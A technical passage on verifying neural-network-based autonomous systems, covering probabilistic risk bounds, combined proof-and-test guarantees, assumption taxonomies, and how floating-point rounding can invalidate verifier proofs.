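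To find an allowed set for TaxiNet, the researchers choose a value of e and allow every distribution that fails with probability at most e in each kind of stretch. A solver then checks whether the survivors' distribution is always allowed. If it isn't, they try a larger e. For dark stretches alone, the check failed at e = 0.27, 0.28, 0.29 and 0.30. Some starting distributions meet these limits, but the aircraft can end the stretch in a worse position than the one it started in, as the car could in the crosswind example.

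The check succeeded with e = 0.01 for bright stretches and with e = 0.306 for bright and dark stretches in any order:

| Number of stretches | Bright only (e = 0.01) | Bright or dark in any order (e = 0.306) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 31% |
| 2 | 2% | 52% |
| 5 | 5% | 84% |
| 10 | 10% | 97% |
| 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

With a 1% risk per stretch, the bound on total risk passes 50% after 69 stretches. To guarantee a total risk below 1% over 100 stretches, e would have to be about 0.0001.

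The 52% risk for two stretches is lower than the 55.1% calculated earlier for two dark stretches because the rule allows fewer starting conditions. The earlier calculation included a 10% chance of starting in the worst state, which has an 82.9% chance of failure in a single dark stretch. This raises the risk in the first dark stretch to about 35%, above the 30.6% limit.

The bound can be very loose. Watson and colleagues also modelled a small racing car that estimates its position from laser measurements. The condition was the type of track segment. For any sequence of straights and right turns, the rule gives e = 0.13, so the bound for four segments is 43%. An exact calculation for four right turns from a good start gives a risk of only 6.9%. When left turns are included, the lowest e they found is 0.74, which makes the bound nearly useless after two segments. Exact calculation gives a risk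 of 34% for four left turns and zero for four straights. A designer could reasonably conclude that the car is closer to ready for a clockwise circuit than an anticlockwise one.

In effect, these results define an operational design domain by road type, with a risk for each type. They assume that the controller always knows which kind of segment the car is in. Ivanov and colleagues' proof didn't need this assumption.

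### Proofs for good conditions, tests for the rest

Weather and traffic can also determine which cases need testing at all. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, describe a tool that combines proofs, simulated tests and stated assumptions into one probability. One of their examples is an emergency braking system with three distance sensors:

- a radar, which the maker guarantees to be accurate if the car ahead is wide enough
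- a laser, which the maker guarantees to be accurate if the air is free of particles such as rain and snow
- a camera with a neural network, which has no guarantee

The system uses the median of the three readings, which always lies between the radar and laser readings or equals one of them. If those two readings are both within half a metre of the true distance, the median is too, however wrong the camera is. The proof therefore relies on the radar and laser and doesn't need to establish anything about the network. This allows its region to be described as "clear air and a wide enough car ahead", a condition that people can understand without knowing anything about pixels.

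About 35% of the simulated cases met both conditions. The researchers spent their whole testing budget on the other 65%. The tool can then combine the two parts:

probability of success ≥ (share of cases inside) × 1 + (share outside) × (success rate that the tests support)

Their second example is a drone that has to fly along a wall in wind. It has one position sensor that is reliable with good satellite reception and another that is reliable in light wind. The table compares the results with those from testing each system as a whole for the same eight hours:

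| | Emergency braking | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated cases covered by the proof | 35% | 53% |
| Guaranteed success rate, whole-system tests | 91.55% | 99.61% |
| Guaranteed success rate, proof and tests | 94.59% | 99.81% |
| Confidence in the guarantee | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The upper bound on the drone's failure rate thus falls from 0.39% to 0.19%. If a system passes all of n independent tests, its failure rate is, with 99.9% confidence, at most about 6.9/n. The tool counts a case covered by the proof as a success without simulating it, so it can get through about twice as many cases in eight hours, which roughly halves the bound. The smaller bound therefore doesn't mean that the drone failed half as often.

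More testing can't raise the guarantee for emergency braking above 99%, because Vin and colleagues assume that the brakes slow the car as specified with a probability of at least 99%. The tool adds up the parts' failure probabilities, a cautious method that works even if the failures tend to occur at different times.

Writing the proofs is becoming less of an obstacle. The braking proofs took a long time to write by hand, while Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. The proof assistant Lean checks both the same way, so their reliability doesn't depend on who wrote them.

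However, the combined figure holds only if the proofs are correct, the makers' guarantees are true, the pieces of evidence are independent, and the simulated cases are a random sample of the cases that matter. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. They also simplify the sensors considerably. In the braking example, the "camera" reading is the true distance plus a little random noise.

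The overall success rate also depends on how often the drone flies in good conditions. Suppose the tests support a success rate of 99.6% outside those conditions. If 53% of flights are inside them, the overall rate is 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.996, or about 99.8%. In a windier place where only 10% of flights are inside, it falls to about 99.6%. An operator can make this adjustment without new tests, but couldn't do so from a single pooled result. The adjustment is valid only if the flights outside good conditions are no harder than before, and a windier place will probably also have stronger gusts.

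### Checking whether the error rates still apply

A team that moves a system to a new place can also measure whether the old error rates still hold there. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that gives two separate probabilities, one that the system is safe according to the model and one that the model fits the new environment.

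Their model also uses a table of estimates for each state, but each estimate is an interval instead of a single probability. If a network makes a certain error in 20 of 200 images, the measured rate is 10%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 6% to 15%. A model checker calculates the lowest chance of success that the intervals allow. Engineers then collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals.

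If someone is 70% confident that the model fits the new environment, and the model guarantees an 80% chance of success when it fits, they can count on a chance of at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. This is a minimum because the system may still be safe if the model doesn't fit, even though the guarantee doesn't apply in that case.

The main test was a simulated agent that had to reach a target without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the target's position. The guaranteed chance of success ranged from 69% to 84%, depending on where the agent started. The researchers then ran it 1,000 times in each of several environments:

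| Environment | Number tested | Runs that succeeded | Confidence that the model fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 | 100% | 65–78% |
| Estimates shifted by 2.45 to 3 units | 10 | 2.5–50.5% | 0% |

The method separates the two groups perfectly, but the test was easy because every shift in the table cut the success rate by about half or more. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they couldn't establish whether those environments fell outside the model. The test doesn't cover cases like a light haze that makes a system slightly less reliable.

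The confidence figures are also less strict than the theorem behind them. The researchers calculate a separate confidence for each small part of the state space. The theorem applies to the lowest of these, but the researchers report the median because parts with little data would otherwise dominate the result. Confidence may therefore be lower than the reported figure in up to half of the parts, possibly including the most dangerous ones.

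The method needs the true state for every estimate it collects in the new environment. Engineers who already have 1,000 complete runs could count the successes instead. In the unchanged environments, that count supports a success rate of at least 99.47% with 99% confidence, a much stronger result than the model's. The model could be more useful where complete runs are dangerous, because engineers could record the network's estimates in fog or glare while a human drives.

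## Does a proof about the model hold for the system that runs?

A verifier that proves the drone contract proves a theorem about a mathematical function whose weights and inputs are exact real numbers. The drone's computer runs an approximation of this function on sensor readings. The theorem applies to the drone only if this computation matches the function closely enough, which engineers have to establish separately.

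### From the model to the machine

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write this step as a formula. It involves four things:

- w, the real system
- e, the conditions in which it operates
- m, the model that engineers analyse
- d, material from the design phase, such as training data and trained networks (the paper writes x)

An abstract guarantee Ĝ is a property of the model and the design material. An operational guarantee G is a property of the real system in its environment, and observation could show it to be false. An assumption A can concern all four things at once, which together form a configuration u. The formula is

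(m, d ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

where ⊨ means "satisfies". In words, if the model satisfies the abstract guarantee and the assumption holds, the real system satisfies the operational guarantee.

For the drone contract, Ĝ is what the verifier proved: the function outputs "clear of conflict" for every list of five numbers within distance 0.28 of the centre. G is what an operator cares about: whenever an actual encounter lies within that distance, the drone's computer issues "clear of conflict". To get from Ĝ to G, A has to include at least the following:

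- The sensors measure the encounter correctly.
- The software rescales the readings in the same way as the engineers did for the proof.
- It passes them to the right one of the 45 networks.
- The weights on board are the ones that the verifier analysed.
- The computer's rounded arithmetic selects the same advisory as exact arithmetic would.

Engineers can relax some of these by guaranteeing the advisory over a smaller region. If sensor errors shift the five numbers by a total of up to 0.02, an encounter at distance 0.27 may reach the network at 0.29, outside the region. Engineers can still guarantee the advisory for actual encounters within 0.26.

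Li and colleagues define an assumption as a necessary condition for a guarantee, but in their formula it is a sufficient one. The formula gives the better definition, because if the weights on board differ slightly from the verified ones, the drone may still issue the right advisory, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will.

### What researchers assume

To find out which assumptions researchers rely on, Li and colleagues analysed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, of which 43 were on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance. They marked every guarantee and every assumption behind it, including assumptions a paper left implicit. They excluded assumptions too vague to be false, such as that the environment "behaves reasonably". They found 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees.

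They then developed a list of 14 types of assumption, revising it until every case fitted, and coded part of the sample twice to check for consistency. One assumption can have several types, so the percentages refer to 637 labels rather than to the 423 assumptions:

| Subject of the assumption | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| How the model represents the system | 35.5% |
| Whether the model is accurate | 14.3% |
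| Fixed tools and data, such as simulators and risk maps | 10.0% |
| Sensing and perception (two types) | 8.5% |
| The environment and other agents | 7.1% |
| The states in which the system starts or operates | 6.0% |
| Neural networks (two types) | 4.0% |
| Everything else | 14.6% |

Safety is the most common kind of guarantee, and a safe decision usually depends on what the system can detect, so the 8.5% share for sensing and perception is low. A low share doesn't by itself show that assumptions are missing, since a system without a neural network needs no assumption about one. But Li and colleagues also found that papers on systems with neural networks mostly treat the networks as generic mathematical functions and rarely describe their specific properties. If a guarantee from one of these papers fails, it is hard to tell whether the network was responsible.

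Many safety guarantees hold only if the system starts in a particular set of states, and papers state this condition fairly often. Two methods that both guarantee safety may therefore cover sets of starting states that don't overlap.

These figures describe published papers, not industrial practice. The broadest type, how the model represents the system, may have absorbed assumptions that belong elsewhere, and page limits may explain some omissions. Li and colleagues make four recommendations:

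- State whether a guarantee depends on where the system starts, and report the shape and size of the starting set.
- State how good the sensing has to be, for example with limits on noise, delay and missing readings, and test how the guarantee changes when sensing gets worse.
- Report measurable properties of the network, such as a limit on how sharply its output can change.
- Identify each source of randomness and the accepted risk.

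For the last one, they suggest a standard form with two probabilities:

Pr<sub>data</sub>[ Pr<sub>runs</sub>[guarantee holds] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

If engineers repeated the data collection many times with α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of the repetitions would produce a system that meets its guarantee in at least 99% of runs.

None of the 14 types is specifically about computer arithmetic, although every proof about a deployed network depends on it.

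### Sums that depend on their order

Most neural networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which stores a fixed number of significant digits and rounds any result that needs more. In the common 64-bit format, whole numbers just above 2<sup>53</sup> (about nine quadrillion) are two apart. The computer can't store 2<sup>53</sup> + 1 and normally rounds it to 2<sup>53</sup>. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use this to show that the order of a calculation can change its result:

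(2<sup>53</sup> + 1) − 2<sup>53</sup> = 0

(2<sup>53</sup> − 2<sup>53</sup>) + 1 = 1

The exact answer is 1. In the 32-bit format, the same thing happens at 2<sup>24</sup>, or about 17 million.

A unit in a neural network may add up hundreds of products, and the order in which it adds them depends on the computer. A graphics processor splits the sum among many cores and may combine the parts differently from one run to the next. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) lists further causes of variation, such as software that chooses between several algorithms for the same layer or merges layers to save time. ONNX, the standard file format for exchanging networks, doesn't specify the order of operations, so a verifier can't determine from such a file exactly what the deployed program will compute.

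The differences between floating-point and exact arithmetic are usually tiny, and they affect a region contract only where two labels have almost the same score. Most verifiers ignore them. According to Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, α,β-CROWN is among the many tools that assume exact arithmetic. α,β-CROWN's proofs in the 2026 competition therefore apply to idealised networks that compute in exact arithmetic.

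Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to show that such theorems can be false for the running program. They darkened a test image until a verifier could only just prove that its label was stable, then searched the part of the supposedly safe region where the proof was closest to failing. They tried this on 64 images with five versions of the software, and in 82 of the 320 cases they found an image in the region that the software labelled differently. Successes ranged from 8 to 32 of the 64 images, depending on the version, although all five versions ran the same networks.

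Rounding also affects the verifier's own calculations, and has occasionally caused Reluplex, the solver behind the early drone regions, to report false counterexamples. Some verifiers now produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. One checker uses exact arithmetic, which makes it slower. This rules out errors from the verifier's arithmetic, but the theorem is still about an idealised network.

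### Networks built to mislead verifiers

A verifier can account for its own rounding and still be wrong about the deployed network. Suppose it has to bound the sum of 1, 1 and 2<sup>53</sup>. It adds the two 1s first and gets 2<sup>53</sup> + 2, which the computer can store exactly, so its lower and upper bounds are both 2<sup>53</sup> + 2. A deployed program that adds the same numbers starting with 2<sup>53</sup> loses each 1 to rounding and outputs 2<sup>53</sup>, which is outside these bounds.

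Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed network might produce. The example shows that a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. Calculating bounds for every possible order of addition would take far too long, and there is no obvious shortcut. For instance, adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always give the lowest possible result.

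They then built networks that recognise handwritten digits normally on some computers and misclassify almost all of them on others, depending on the precision or order of the arithmetic. The networks labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in the normal state and 0.11% in the other. With the same software and the same type of graphics processor, one network scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in groups of ten.

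Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on 100 images per network:

| What the network reacts to | Where the hidden behaviour appeared | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 of 2 precisions | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest version | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
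| Order of addition, hardest version | 0 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |

The last row is open to dispute because no environment in the test triggered the hidden behaviour, so none contradicted the verifiers. Szász and colleagues count this as a failure because some other computer might add the numbers in the triggering order. The result for precision is harder to dismiss, since engineers often reduce a network's precision to make it faster.

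### The risk in ordinary networks

Those networks failed because someone designed them to. A manufacturer that trains its own networks needs to know how often rounding invalidates a proof when nobody has tampered with the weights.

Murray studied this for a simple kind of verifier. It calculates an upper limit L on how fast the lead of the winning score can shrink as the input changes. If the lead is greater than L × ε, no change of size ε or less can alter the label. For example, if L is 8 and ε is 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most 2.4, so a lead of 2.5 is enough. The lead usually shrinks more slowly than L allows, and this slack might have been enough to absorb rounding errors.

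Murray searched for false certificates, meaning test images that the verifier had certified although the network gave a different label to another image within the permitted distance. The search covered three ordinary image classifiers and altered versions of them, in which rounding errors were far larger (about a million times for the digits):

| Images | False certificates, ordinary network | False certificates, altered network |
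|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0 | 24 (0.25% of certified images) |
| Clothing | 0 | 204 (2.5%) |
| Photographs of objects and animals | 0 | 370 (7.9%) |

The alterations reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points and left the verifier's calculation of L unchanged, so the verifier could not distinguish the two versions. The search can miss cases, so the true numbers may be higher, including for the ordinary networks. Murray did find false certificates for the ordinary networks by looking almost exactly on the boundary between two labels, but only for permitted changes of about two millionths or less, far below the usual limits of 0.14 to 0.3 for these networks.

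In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) translated competition networks into C, a programming language common in embedded computers, and reran the counterexamples that verifiers had reported for 208 properties. A counterexample still worked for 206 of them. The result concerns failed properties rather than proofs, but it also suggests that rounding seldom changes the verdict on an ordinary network.

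For a car that uses 32-bit arithmetic and a network trained by its own manufacturer, rounding is therefore probably a much smaller problem than images that fall outside every verified region. The risk from rounding is greater if the network comes from a supplier that the manufacturer can't fully trust, or if the computer uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers.

### Making the proof fit the computer

If a computer always performs the same operations in the same order, a verifier can follow that order and account for each rounding step. Szász and colleagues expect bounds calculated this way to be sound in deployment. *TAO* (2025) mentions tools that can recover the order by measurement, and software libraries that make results reproducible but slow computation considerably.

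Murray instead calculates a limit on the rounding error that holds for any order of addition. The condition for a certificate becomes

lead − L × ε − (E<sub>1</sub> + E<sub>2</sub>) > 0

The verifier measures the lead at the centre of the region, where rounding may have made it look too large by up to E<sub>1</sub>. At another point in the region, rounding may reduce the lead by up to E<sub>2</sub>. This stricter test rejected every known false certificate and took a few milliseconds per image on a laptop. The share of certified images fell from 95.7% to 95.5% for the digits and from 46.1% to 18.9% for the photographs. Comparing the network with a 64-bit copy of itself raised the share for photographs to 33.0%. The method certified nothing at 16 bits, and Murray's implementation covers only one simple type of network.

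Another remedy is to change the arithmetic. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point numbers, which are whole multiples of a fixed step and have a bounded rounding error. Whole numbers give the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the available space (the conversion on Ariane 5 failed because a value didn't fit). Jia and Rinard describe a version for ordinary processors. If a layer's inputs are multiples of s<sub>0</sub> and its weights are multiples of s<sub>1</sub>, every exact sum is a multiple of s<sub>0</sub>s<sub>1</sub>. Rounding the computed sum to the nearest such multiple removes any error smaller than half of s<sub>0</sub>s<sub>1</sub>. With s<sub>0</sub> = s<sub>1</sub> = 0.01, it removes all errors below 0.00005. But restricting the weights creates a new function that needs its own proof, and mainstream verifiers aren't designed for whole-number arithmetic.

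Engineers could also verify the program itself rather than an idealised network, which can reveal the effects of rounding. Manino and colleagues give the example of the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in their units. In exact arithmetic it always increases with x, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x. They tested eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers, allowing 15 minutes of processor time for each. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% wrongly, and reached no conclusion on the rest. CBMC gave the most correct answers, with 371 right and 121 wrong. All of its errors were false alarms, but another tool, PeSCo, declared ten unsafe programs safe. The largest network in the test had 170,000 parameters, far fewer than many image networks.

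For networks with few inputs, there is a much simpler solution. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, round the inputs before they reach the network. For a version of the drone system, they allow 32 distances, 41 values for each of the two angles and 4 for each of the two speeds:

32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 possible inputs

Running a network on all of them took less than a second and produced a complete table of its behaviour. Engineers can then check a safety property by looking up the relevant entries. If they run the network on the drone's own computer, the table already includes every effect of rounding. They must run it exactly as the drone will, because even the size of the group can change a network's behaviour, as it did for the digit network.

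Bak and Tran later extended the idea to the closed loop. It doesn't work for cameras, because there are far too many possible images.

### Changes that void a proof

A match between model and machine can also end when somebody changes the system. The consequences depend on which part changes:

| Change | Does the proof about the network still hold? | What engineers have to check again |
|---|---|---|
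| Retraining | No | The network |
| New camera | Yes | Which images arrive, and whether their labels are right |
| New processor, software library or precision | Yes, in exact arithmetic | Rounding |
| New scaling of the inputs | Yes | What the numbers in the contract stand for |
| Heavier vehicle or weaker brakes | Yes | The closed loop |

Retraining produces a different function, even with the same data and settings. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* cites a study in which repeating a training run on different platforms changed accuracy by 2.9%. The new network may be better on average and still fail in a region where the old one was safe.

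Replacing the camera doesn't change the network or its region contracts, but the same red light now produces different pixel values, so any earlier evidence that images of red lights fall into verified regions no longer applies. Perception contracts also need new tests, because the measured errors included those of the old camera. The same paper cites a 6% difference in accuracy when researchers accounted for the whole image pipeline, including camera noise and image processing.

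New hardware may require only a new rounding analysis. Murray's error limit still holds on a processor that adds the same 32-bit numbers in a different order, but not on one that switches to 16-bit numbers. Jia and Rinard warned in 2020 that even a faster algorithm for the same layer can invalidate a proof that accounts for the rounding in a particular implementation. A routine software update could therefore void a guarantee even if the network stays the same.

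If the proof consists of contracts, as in the crosswind example by Daggitt and colleagues, engineers only have to verify the retrained network against the same specification. For networks as small as the drone's, this may take minutes. If the new network fails in some regions, however, the proof no longer covers those regions.

Reusing the verifier's earlier work could save more time. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) presents a way to do this for a series of related questions about one network. A verifier often finds that certain units can't all be switched on at once anywhere in a region. The same is true in any smaller region inside it, so the verifier can skip those combinations there. The method made verification up to 1.9 times as fast. But these exclusions depend on the network's weights, so they may not hold after retraining.

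A proof about one network can carry over to a new one if the two networks are similar enough. Murray mentions methods that bound how far the outputs of a network and its compressed version can differ within a region. Suppose the correct label leads by at least 0.5 throughout a region in the old network, and no score differs by more than 0.2 in the new one. The lead can then shrink by at most 0.4, so the label stays the same. If scores can differ by 0.3, the lead could disappear, and engineers would have to verify the region again.
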